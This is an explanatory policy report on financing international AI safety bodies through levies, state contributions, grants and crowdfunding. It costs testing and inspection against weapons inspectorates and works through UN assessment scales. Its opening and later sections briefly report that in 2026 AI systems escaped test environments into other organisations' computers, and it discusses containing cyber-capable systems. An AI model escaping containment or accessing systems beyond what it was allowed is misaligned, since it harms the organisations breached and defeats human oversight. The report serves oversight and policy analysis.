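# Paying for global AI safety institutions: company levies, state contributions, foundations and crowdfunding

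## Why AI safety bodies are hard to fund, and who pays for them now

An AI safety body is an organisation that sets safety standards for artificial intelligence, tests AI systems, records incidents or inspects the companies that build them. Some are public and some are private, and most of the public ones with substantial budgets answer to a single government. In 2026, after AI systems had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers, heads of government, scientists and AI companies asked for an international body. They described its duties at some length but said very little about who would pay for it.

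Existing and proposed bodies fall roughly into four kinds, with very different costs. A scientific panel reviews research and reports on it to governments, so it needs authors, meetings and a small secretariat. A testing institute examines AI systems itself, so it has to buy computing power and hire engineers who could earn more at the companies whose products they test. A standards authority writes the rules that developers should meet, and the AI companies are planning one of their own. An inspectorate checks inside companies whether they follow the rules, and if it is also a regulator, it can punish those that don't. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported on 10 November that Australia intends to create a regulator, and that companies will have to notify the government of security incidents and let independent evaluators examine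 their models. One organisation can do several of these jobs, and most of the 2026 proposals combine at least two.

Such a body could get money from four sources. Governments could charge technology companies a levy, a compulsory payment reserved for a stated purpose. States could contribute in proportion to the size of their economies. Foundations and wealthy donors could make grants, and members of the public could give small sums through crowdfunding.

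### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good when it benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A lower risk of an AI disaster is a public good. If inspectors stop a dangerous system from escaping onto the internet, people in countries that never paid the inspectors are as safe as people in countries that did. This makes it tempting to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

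A state can gain by leaving others to fund a safety body, even when the body is well worth having. Suppose ten states are each deciding whether to contribute $10, and every $10 the body spends reduces risk by an amount worth $3 to each of them. Each contribution then produces $30 of benefit. If all ten pay, each state receives 10 × $3 = $30 and ends up $20 ahead. If one state stays out while the other nine pay, it receives 9 × $3 = $27 and spends nothing, so it ends up $27 ahead. Staying out gains a state $7 whatever the others do, because its own $10 contribution brings it only $3 of benefit.

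| Other states that pay | Net result of paying | Net result of not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$7 | $0 |
| 3 | $2 | $9 |
| 6 | $11 | $18 |
| 9 | $20 | $27 |

If every government reasons this way, none of them pays and each gains nothing, when each would have gained $20 if all ten had paid. This problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, where *c* is the payment, *b* is what one payment is worth to each state and *n* is the number of states. In this example, 3 < 10 < 30.

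A group smaller than ten can still come out ahead. Four payers each receive $12 for their $10, whereas three would each receive only $9. A club of exactly four is fairly stable because if one member leaves, the other three lose money and have reason to stop paying, which leaves the departing member with nothing instead of a net $2. A club of five is less stable because a member that leaves can expect the other four to keep paying, and so collects $12 for free instead of a net $5. Small clubs can therefore hold together without a treaty, but they buy much less safety than all ten states would want, and the states outside do better than the members.

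States may also benefit unequally. Suppose one state's payment returns $12 to that state and $2 to each of the other nine. The total is still $30, but this state will pay even if no other state does. Something like this probably explains why national testing institutes have budgets while the international body has none. A government that tests AI models at home gains standing abroad and learns things about its own hospitals and banks that it need not share.

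The example leaves out two things that matter for AI. First, it assumes that all the governments agree about the $3. President Trump has called fears about AI's risks a hoax, according to a Bloomberg column that Mint carried in September 2026. A government that holds this view isn't free riding when it declines to pay, because it expects no benefit from the body. A treaty that requires everyone to pay may win over a free rider, who does want the body to exist, but it offers nothing to a government that sees no need for one.

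The example also treats all dollars alike. Inspectors and testers need access as well as money, and the government of the country where a developer works has a large say over access. Britain's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute tests new models, but the American government was able to block American laboratories from giving it early access to theirs. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report of 13 October 2026, mentions that the Trump administration had just lifted that block.

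### Who pays today

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is nevertheless the world's best-funded agency for testing the newest AI models, according to the column in Mint. It has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. AISI is a directorate of the British science ministry and is funded by general taxation. Ministers allotted it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, as Civil Service World reported in *Spending Review*. The £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. Spread evenly over those four years, AISI's share would be £60 million a year, close to the column's figure.

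The autumn Budget of 28 October 2026 added £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts this at $161 million, and the other dollar figures here use the same rate. The annual increase is unclear because the press accounts don't say what period the money covers. If it is spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027-28 to 2029-30, AISI's annual budget rises from £66 million (about $89 million) to roughly £106 million ($142 million). If it all arrives in one year, that year's budget is £186 million (about $250 million).

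The AI industry wanted this increase. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, lists greater funding for AISI among its requests to the Treasury. A charitable explanation is that companies benefit from a tester their customers trust. But they also had little to lose by asking, because AISI cannot compel them to do anything, laboratories give it access voluntarily, and taxpayers cover its costs.

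The same Budget shows how a company contribution can look larger than it is. Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would back a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million, alongside £100 million from the government. techUK's summary specifies that the companies' share consists of "AI model credits and access". Credits let the laboratory's staff use the donors' products, but they do not pay salaries or rent. They also cost the donor less than their list price if it has spare computing capacity.

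In the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, the equivalent agency gets $10 million a year, about a ninth of AISI's budget before the Budget increase. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) gave the same figure in May 2024, in its account of a paper in *Science* by 25 experts, who compared it with the $6.7 billion of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison somewhat overstates the case for more money, since the FDA licenses and inspects whole industries and the American AI institute does neither, but it does give an idea of what a full regulator costs.

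If the column's ranking is right, the other national institutes are smaller than AISI, so £66 million is an upper limit for each of them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) described a network of such institutes that was just emerging. Australia's planned regulator would have much stronger powers than the institutes, but Mayger, reporting the announcement, gives no budget and does not say who will pay for it.

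The international bodies so far are a scientific panel and a forum for talks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whose three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. It presented its first assessment in Geneva in July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which 170 countries attended. Such a panel is cheap compared with a testing institute, but even so, funding is limited. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the safety discussions in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they asked for a dedicated trust fund, like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to pay for poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups to take part in the talks. This was their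 only explicit request for money, and it did not cover testing or inspection.

Before the UN set up its panel, the British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching an international scientific report on advanced AI, according to Pouget and colleagues. The report had a narrow scope and a short first mandate. This fits the unequal version of the ten-state example, in which one state values the good enough to go first and the others share in the result.

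### The calls of 2026 and the states that stayed away

Some of the early calls for an international AI safety body came from AI companies. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", Gizmodo reported. Anthropic had published a similar statement the week before.

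Governments followed on 21 September, when Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement at the UN in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway,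 Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The text does not specify a sum, a payer or a formula for sharing costs, yet several of its requests are expensive. Independent evaluators must be paid. The signatories also ask that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation", which most countries would need somebody else to pay for. However, a two-page appeal is not the place for a budget, and the signatories committed only to exploring the idea. The Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the statement is not binding, establishes no agency and sets no capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

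Several large economies did not sign, which matters more for funding than the lack of a budget. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the absentees. The United States and China have the two largest economies, so any contribution in proportion to economic size would lose its two largest payers. Most leading AI developers are also based in those two countries, so the signatories could not count on the companies' home governments to collect a levy and would have to charge the companies on their sales abroad.

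Not all the absent states object to the idea. Stanciuc noted that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency, and the French government had asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. By contrast, Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. It adds that the states pushing hardest for global safeguards are mainly consumers of AI and do not host the leading companies. By the reasoning of the ten-state example, there may well be enough of these states to form a self-funding club, but much of the risk they want to reduce arises outside it.

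China's position is less clear. At the Security Council in September, its representative called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China has also started the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Mills says began in July with 29 signatory countries. If China pays for that body, it has an obvious excuse not to pay for a rival one.

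On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter proposing an international oversight body. It would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry, eventually public, of serious incidents. Neither CNA's report nor *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* mentions any proposal for funding it. That is a step back from 2024, when Hinton and 24 co-authors asked governments in *Science* to give oversight institutions far more money than almost any current plan provided.

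Some experts doubt that the incidents call for a new body. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter, has argued that they were mainly engineering failures, and the letter itself called some of them "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If ordinary care would have prevented the break-ins, the cheapest remedy is for developers to spend more on their own security, and an international body needs only enough money to write standards and check compliance. If capable systems will get past careful developers too, the body needs its own testers and a much bigger budget.

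Governments have made a few decisions since then, but none funds an international inspectorate. Britain enlarged its own institute and Australia announced its own regulator. In late November, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) says the resolution is about supporting the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and that Brazil, India and China voted for it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian outlets report 42. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

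The United States and the European Union both objected to the draft. According to CNews, the Western states mainly resisted its passages on sharing technology with developing countries. The European Union thus opposed a resolution supporting existing UN bodies, although its Commission president had signed the September call for a new institution. States that disagree about what the UN should do with AI are unlikely to agree soon on how to pay for it.

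### Four tests for a source of money

Four questions apply to any source of money for a safety body, and AISI's grant from the British Treasury is a convenient example.

AISI's $89 million would cover about 30 per cent of the budget of a hypothetical international safety body that costs $300 million a year. Four or five governments as willing to pay as Britain's could fund all of it, if they were prepared to spend the money jointly rather than at home.

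AI safety bodies need steady funding because testers need contracts that run for years, and a standard is of little use if nobody is left to update it. AISI's funding settlement runs to 2030, which is long for a public budget. But a later government can still cut it, and AISI has no income of its own.

A safety body's independence depends on whether its funders can punish it for an unwelcome finding. AISI takes no fees from the companies it tests, and the column in Mint praises it for having no commercial conflict of interest. But it is part of a government ministry, and the government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The companies can also refuse AISI access, which gives them leverage over it even though they don't fund it.

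The Treasury grant to AISI gives AI developers no reason to change their behaviour, because careful and careless developers alike pay nothing. A levy could give them a reason to behave better, for instance if it rose with the risks a company takes, but it could also lead companies to move or relabel whatever it is charged on. State contributions also affect the payers' behaviour, because a government that has paid its share may feel entitled to a vote, a senior post or a say over which models the inspectors look at first.

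## Working out what the body will cost

The budget of an international safety body depends mostly on which jobs governments give it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists possible jobs, from building scientific consensus and setting standards to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. The hypothetical $300 million body (from here on, the example body) reviews research, keeps a registry of incidents, writes standards, tests models and inspects developers. A body that did only the cheap jobs could run on a sixth of that budget.

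### From reviewing research to inspecting laboratories

Reviewing research is cheap because scientists volunteer their time. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, proposed a panel of volunteer experts and cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a precedent. The IPCC doesn't pay its authors, but their universities and governments keep paying their salaries. An AI panel on this model would have to pay for a secretariat, travel, meetings and translation. It could work from published research, so it would need no access to confidential models and hardly any computing power.

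An incident registry needs engineers who can tell a serious failure from a trivial one, and someone on duty at night if its reports are to serve as warnings. It also needs good security, since a report may describe an unfixed weakness. The UN advisory body suggested a more modest arrangement in which governments would voluntarily share serious incidents at a twice-yearly dialogue, which would cost little more than the meeting.

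The main costs of setting standards are salaries and meetings. Drafters could build on existing work, as the UN advisory body counted 117 AI-related standards from four standards organisations by mid-2024. But Ho and colleagues expected an international organisation to have trouble keeping its standards up to date with the technology, so drafting is ongoing work and the drafters need permanent posts.

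Costs jump when the body tests models, partly because AI companies want the same staff and pay better than international organisations do. *Inspector (P-3)*, a 2026 job advertisement from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), estimates an inspector's pay at $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. Even the OPCW's director of verification would earn only about $191,000 a year, according to *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*.

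Testers also use a lot of computing power. They have to give a model many tasks and repeat each one, because a model that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth attempt. Tasks that take an AI agent hours cost far more to run than questions with short answers. A tester that holds confidential models also has to guard them about as well as the developer does, because thieves will otherwise target the tester.

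The budgets of national institutes give a rough idea of the total. Britain's AISI has a budget of $89 million, or at most $890,000 for each of its technical staff. The American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024, or roughly $830,000 per employee, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Both figures cover research and administration as well as testing, but they suggest that a tester costs several times a chemical weapons inspector's salary.

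Inspection adds the costs of travel, equipment and time on site. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine a company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. To do this, they need to see training processes and records of how the company allocates its computing power, and to interview staff. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The paper considers the top two levels infeasible for now, both technically and organisationally, so more money would have to go to research on how to do such inspections before it could pay for them.

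### What weapons inspectorates spend

Three treaty bodies already do something comparable for nuclear and chemical weapons. The nuclear test ban organisation (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions. The organisation had 340 staff in July 2025 and a budget of $139.31 million, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), and CTBTO gives the same budget for 2026. That is about $410,000 per employee, including equipment. The money does not pay for any real inspections, because the treaty allows them only once it has entered into force. That requires ratification by 44 particular states, and only 35 of them have ratified it.

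The member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections, approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The verification budget pays for 210 inspections under the treaty's article on the civilian chemical industry, along with other checks. Dividing it by 210 gives about €158,000 ($185,000) per inspection, which overstates the cost of a visit because the budget also covers the other checks.

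The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is much larger, but it spends most of its regular budget on work other than inspections. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the 2026 regular budget at €442.1 million. Safeguards, the checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, take 39 per cent of the operating part of that budget. The rest goes to nuclear power, medicine, farming, safety and administration. Politicians who want an IAEA for AI usually mean the safeguards work, which costs about $200 million a year.

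| Body | Budget for 2026 | Approximate dollars | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | $139.3 million | $139 million | Monitoring network, data centre, preparation for inspections |
| OPCW, whole | €82.9 million | $97 million | Verification, assistance to states, administration |
| OPCW, verification only | €33.2 million | $39 million | 210 industry inspections and other checks |
| IAEA, regular budget | €442.1 million | just over $500 million | All programmes, including safeguards |
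| IAEA, safeguards only | €172.4 million | $197 million | More than 3,000 field checks a year |

The conversions use the CTBTO's 2025 rate of $1 to €0.856. The IAEA charges its members €146.0 million plus $26.5 million for safeguards, and adds the two figures as if one euro equalled one dollar. The safeguards row takes this into account.

For this money, the IAEA carried out field checks at more than 1,300 sites in 2024. Nuclear Engineering International reported that its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. If they still do, safeguards cost about $14,000 per day in the field, including the analysts and laboratories at headquarters. Across the agency's regular operations, staff account for 74 per cent of spending, and travel and equipment for about 4 per cent each.

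### The example body's budget

The example body has 505 staff. Its 300 technical specialists each cost $400,000 a year, including pension, insurance and recruitment, and its other 205 employees cost $200,000 each. The specialists would earn considerably more than OPCW inspectors, though many could earn even more at an AI company. The example also assumes that developers have to let the testers use their models for free.

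| Budget line | Cost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | $10 million | Unpaid experts; 20 secretariat staff ($4 million); meetings, travel and translation ($6 million) |
| Incident registry | $20 million | 20 specialists and 20 other staff ($12 million); secure systems ($8 million) |
| Standards | $20 million | 30 specialists and 15 other staff ($15 million); meetings and delegates' travel ($5 million) |
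| Model testing | $120 million | 150 specialists ($60 million); computing ($50 million); outside laboratories ($10 million) |
| Inspection | $40 million | 60 inspectors ($24 million); travel ($2.5 million); equipment and analysis ($13.5 million) |
| Security | $40 million | 40 specialists ($16 million); protected buildings and isolated networks ($24 million) |
| Administration | $40 million | 150 staff ($30 million); offices and services ($10 million) |
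| Reserve | $10 million | Late payments and emergencies |
| **Total** | **$300 million** | |

The testing line covers 30 models a year at $4 million each, with five specialists working for a year on each model. Computing costs $1.67 million per model, which would pay for 1,000 tasks with 20 attempts at each if an attempt costs about $83. The cost per attempt is the least certain number in the budget. If AI agents take on longer tasks and it rises to $250, the total computing bill triples to $150 million and the whole budget rises to $400 million.

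Pay matters nearly as much. Spending an extra $100,000 on each of the 300 specialists would add $30 million, a tenth of the budget. If the body had to spend $800,000 per specialist to match the companies' offers, it would need $420 million to do the same work.

The inspection line pays for 50 visits a year, each by five people for two weeks, which is enough to visit ten developers five times each. That is 50 × 5 × 14 = 3,500 days in the field at about $11,400 a day, somewhat below the IAEA's $14,000. The administration line may well be too low. It is 13 per cent of the total, whereas management and administration take 22 per cent of the IAEA's operating budget. At the IAEA's share, the example body would spend $66 million on administration, and the extra $26 million would probably come out of testing.

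Two other sizes are worth costing. The $50 million version has only the panel and the registry. The $1 billion version keeps inspectors permanently at developers' laboratories and data centres.

| Budget line | $50 million version | Example body | $1 billion version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Incident registry | $20 million | $20 million | $30 million |
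| Standards | none | $20 million | $30 million |
| Model testing | none | $120 million | $300 million |
| Inspection | none | $40 million | $400 million |
| Security | $8 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| Administration | $10 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Reserve | $2 million | $10 million | $30 million |

Permanent inspection costs so much because staffing one post day and night, 168 hours a week, takes about five people. Five posts at each of 20 sites therefore need 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 inspectors, who cost $200 million. Monitoring equipment costs another $130 million, and travel and field offices $70 million. The testing budget covers 350 specialists ($140 million), computing ($130 million) and outside laboratories ($30 million).

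This version could be cheaper if some of the monitoring can be automated. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals, cameras and remote data links, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes new remote data transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates. It is much less clear what the equivalent of a seal would be for a data centre, where the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve an ordinary chatbot. Since the most thorough audits are not yet feasible, a new body would struggle to spend $1 billion well in its first year, so it makes more sense to start at $300 million and plan for growth.

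### Why inspection needs guaranteed income

A panel that writes reports can tolerate late funding. If it has $10 million in the bank, it can finish its current report. If the next grant arrives six months late, the next report will be delayed by six months, but the first will be just as useful.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They therefore recommend automatic monitoring between in-depth audits, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. If an inspectorate runs out of money for six months, nobody outside the companies checks what they release in that time.

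Most of the CTBTO's costs have come after the building work. It has received about $3.1 billion since 1997 and put around 80 per cent of this into verification, including $558 million for installing and upgrading stations. For every dollar it spent on stations, it spent about $3.50 on other verification work, such as running the network and analysing the data. A donor who offers to build a testing laboratory for the example body is therefore offering to pay for the smaller part of the laboratory's total cost.

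Staff costs make the problem worse, because an employer can't quickly stop paying people on fixed contracts. The example body's 505 employees cost $161 million, which leaves $139 million for everything else. If a quarter of its income, $75 million, fails to arrive and the body keeps its staff, it has to cut everything else by 75 ÷ 139, or 54 per cent. In general, if staff costs are a share *s* of the budget and a share *f* of income is missing, the rest of the budget shrinks by *f* ÷ (1 − *s*). At the IAEA, where *s* is 0.74, losing a quarter of income would wipe out 96 per cent of non-staff spending, leaving very little for inspectors' travel.

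### What underfunding looks like

An underfunded inspectorate tends to do less work, in ways outsiders may not notice, and rarely closes. The OPCW will carry out 210 industry inspections in 2026 and plans 241 for 2027. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) says 241 a year was the norm before the COVID-19 pandemic.

India did not accept that money was the reason. India's *Administrative and Financial Matters*, an earlier statement on the draft budget, argued that the organisation could afford 241 inspections without any increase. The budget partly supports this. Between 2026 and 2027 the verification chapter grows by about €963,000 while the number of inspections rises by 31, or only about €31,000 for each extra visit. This is a rough estimate, because other items in the chapter may have changed too. If it is close to right, the OPCW saved about 1 per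 cent of its budget by giving up 13 per cent of its industry inspections, which suggests that cancelling visits saves very little once an inspectorate has paid for its staff and equipment.

The IAEA has lost spending power to inflation. It had proposed raising its budget by 3.8 per cent a year to keep up with prices, but its members kept the budget flat, which took €51 million out of the plan for 2026 and 2027. *The Agency's Draft Budget Update for 2027* (2026), a statement by the G-77 and China group of developing countries, called the second flat year another reduction of 3.8 per cent. The agency's regular budget also doesn't cover €51 million of the nuclear verification work it wants to do in 2026. This work is 23 per cent of its total verification plan and can go ahead only with voluntary contributions.

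A tight budget may also influence how many checks an inspectorate thinks it needs. The IAEA has revised its method for deciding how closely to inspect certain states. For almost all of them, the expected number of field checks stayed the same or fell, which the agency described as consistent with the need to stay within existing resources. This may reflect better targeting, since the new method directs effort towards the most sensitive material, but an outsider cannot easily distinguish that from rationing. The budget problem is easier to see at the CTBTO, where the EU has voiced concern that a flat budget for 2026 and 2027 will harm the upkeep of monitoring stations.

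An underfunded AI tester would have the same problems, and vacancies would probably come first. If 30 of the example body's 150 testing posts were empty, it could test 24 models a year at its usual standard and leave six untested. Or it could test all 30 less thoroughly, which would be harder for the public to notice. Funding may not be enough to fill the posts. The OPCW had funding for a director of verification but had to reopen its search in 2026.

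The body may also be tempted to borrow computing power from the companies. If developers lent all the computing power for testing, the example body would save $50 million, but 42 per cent of its testing resources would come from the companies whose models it tests. A lender could limit the number of attempts or see which tasks the testers were running, and might be able to work out what they were looking for. Developers already have a good deal of influence over outside assessments that use confidential information, including their timing, scope and publication, according to Brundage and colleagues. Testers have to borrow the models in any case, since only the developers have them, but the law can require developers to provide them on fixed terms. A company that lends computing power voluntarily can withdraw it at any time.

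## Sharing the cost among states

A treaty can oblige its members to pay. The sum each member owes is its assessed contribution, and a scale of assessments lists every member's percentage share. The UN's scale is the natural starting point for an AI safety body, since almost every state already pays by it and the IAEA and many other organisations adapt it for their own budgets.

### How the UN works out each share

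The UN tries to charge states according to their capacity to pay. The current scale, in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), runs from 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts with gross national income, the total that a country's residents and companies earn in a year, usually converted to dollars at market exchange rates. The UN averages this income over three years and over six, works out a scale from each average and takes the mean of the two scales. Averaging softens the effect of a boom or a currency swing, but a country that falls into recession still pays a share based on its higher income in earlier years.

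Countries below the World Bank's high-income line ($13,846 per head in 2023) then subtract 12.5 per cent of their external debt from their income, on the assumption that they repay it over eight years. Repayment takes about 9.5 years, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), so the deduction is somewhat generous. The deduction shifts only about 0.77 percentage points of the UN budget between groups of states.

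The discount for low income per head moves about ten times as much. It goes to countries whose income per head, after the debt deduction, is below the world average, which was $11,473 for the six years to 2022. The discount is 80 per cent of the gap. A country at half the world average is 50 per cent below it, so it gets 40 per cent off. Put together, the income that the UN counts is

(*Y* − 0.125*D*) × (1 − 0.8 × (*T* − *y*) ÷ *T*)

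where *Y* is national income, *D* is external debt, *y* is income per head after the debt deduction and *T* is the world average.

For a country of 20 million people with an income of $100 billion and debts of $40 billion, the debt deduction lowers income to $95 billion, or $4,750 per head. That is 58.6 per cent below the world average, so the discount is 46.9 per cent and the UN counts only $50.5 billion. States above the average cover the discounts, which adds 13.6 per cent to their shares. A rich country with the same $100 billion therefore pays as if it earned $113.6 billion, or 2.25 times as much as the poorer country. When a country's income per head passes the world average, its bill also jumps by 13.6 per cent, even if its income has hardly grown.

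Finally, the UN applies three limits. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent of the budget, no least developed country pays more than 0.01 per cent, and no member pays more than 22 per cent. Only the United States reaches the ceiling. It earns about a quarter of the world's income, so the ceiling saves it money at the other members' expense.

Some members of the UN committee that reviews the formula want to narrow the discount, because most of it doesn't go to the poorest countries. Of the 133 countries that receive it, 106 are middle-income, and 51 upper-middle-income countries get almost a third of the relief. If only countries below the World Bank's low-income line of $1,053 per head qualified, the discount would shift 0.13 percentage points of the budget instead of 8.5. Other members reply that the world average is a sound dividing line and that countries lose the discount as they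 grow richer. The committee put off the question for another year when it met in June 2025, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page. The founders of an AI body have good reason to copy the UN's formula, because if they wrote their own, they would have to settle this dispute themselves.

### What each state would owe

The table applies the UN scale to the example body's $300 million budget. It also shows what happens if some states stay out and the others have to cover the full budget.

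| State | UN share | All UN members join | United States stays out | Only UNIDO's members join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $66.0 million | – | – |
| China | 20.004% | $60.0 million | $66.0 million | $66.0 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $20.8 million | $28.0 million | $38.2 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $17.1 million | $23.0 million | $31.4 million |
| India | 1.106% | $3.3 million | $4.5 million | $6.1 million |
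| Burundi | 0.001% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Without the United States, the remaining UN shares add up to 78 per cent. The simplest way to cover the gap is to multiply each share by 100 ÷ 78, a rise of 28 per cent. But this would take China to 25.6 per cent, or $76.9 million, well above the ceiling. If the body kept the ceiling, China would pay $66 million and the other states would cover the remaining $10.9 million, so their shares would rise by about 35 per cent instead of 28.

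Existing organisations have faced the same problem. The United States, for example, is not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity. In the scale sent to members (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025), China pays exactly 22 per cent, and most other shares are 30 per cent above their UN level. The increase would be 35 per cent if the European Union did not pay 2.5 per cent as a member in its own right. A 2.5 per cent share from the EU would bring the example body $7.5 million a year.

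UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, has lost more of its big payers. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Australia are not members, and the 173 countries that are members account for only 62.5 per cent of the UN scale. According to UNIDO's *Scale of assessments for the fiscal period 2026–2027* (2025), China's share is again capped at 22 per cent, and most other members pay 1.84 times their UN share.

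If neither China nor the United States joined the example body, Japan would owe about $36 million and Germany about $29 million. Germany's contribution would be a third of what Britain was spending on its own AI Security Institute before the last Budget. Rich countries could therefore pay for the body without the two largest economies, provided that most of them joined. A small group would find it much harder. The leaders of Finland, Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore all signed the September call for an international institution. Together, these eight countries carry 13.9 per cent of the UN scale, or $42 million of the $300 million. If they had to raise the whole $300 million in the same proportions, Germany would owe $122 million.

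The body should also expect its main payers to change. Japan once paid more than 20 per cent of the UN budget, its delegate recalled in a debate reported by IISD, a research institute. It now pays less than 7 per cent. China's rate for UN peacekeeping rose from 18.7 per cent in 2024 to 23.8 per cent in 2025, according to a United Nations table. An increase of that size would add $15 million to a state's contribution to the example body.

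The five permanent members of the Security Council, who can veto peacekeeping missions, pay a higher share of UN peacekeeping costs than of the regular budget. In 2025 their surcharge was about 19 per cent. If the example body gave the United States and China permanent seats on its board and charged them the same surcharge, they would owe $78.5 million and $71.4 million respectively. The other members would together pay $24 million less, but in exchange they would be giving influence over the body to the two states that most need monitoring.

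### Other ways of dividing the bill

The IAEA charges its largest payer a larger share of its budget than the UN does. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets that state's basic rate at 25 per cent, and most other states pay about 4 per cent less than their UN share. At these rates, the United States would owe the example body $75 million and China $57.7 million.

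The IAEA also gives some members relief on the cost of safeguards, but is phasing it out over periods of up to 25 years. In 2026 only one group still gets a discount, and its members pay 88 per cent of their basic rate. A state in this group with a basic rate of 0.1 per cent owes about €152,000 for safeguards instead of €172,000. Thirty-two members outside the relief scheme make up the shortfall.

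There is a similar case for charging poor states less for AI inspections, since most of them have no frontier developer to inspect. It would cost the others very little. The 129 UN members with the smallest shares, two-thirds of the membership, together pay 1.7 per cent of the budget. Excusing all of them from the example body's $160 million testing and inspection lines would add $2.8 million to the other members' combined bills.

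The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lets governments decide how much to pay. A 2014 ITU briefing described the ITU and the Universal Postal Union as the only UN agencies that do this. Contributions are measured in units of 318,000 Swiss francs a year, or about $400,000. Each state commits to a number of units at a conference held every four years, which makes income fairly predictable between conferences. The largest contributors pay for as many as 40 units, according to the ITU, while the least developed countries can choose as little as a sixteenth of a unit.

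Large states choose to pay the ITU far less than the UN would charge them. The United States announced in 2022 that it would raise its contribution from 30 units to 35, and China had already raised its own from 14 to 20, according to ITU's *Countries increasing their contributions*. Assessed contributions in the 2024 budget came to 129.6 million francs, according to ITU's *Choice of class of contribution for defraying the Union's expenses*. That makes 35 units worth 8.6 per cent of the total and 20 units worth 4.9 per cent. At those rates, the example body would get $26 million from the United States and $15 million from China. If every other state paid its normal UN share, the body would be about $86 million short.

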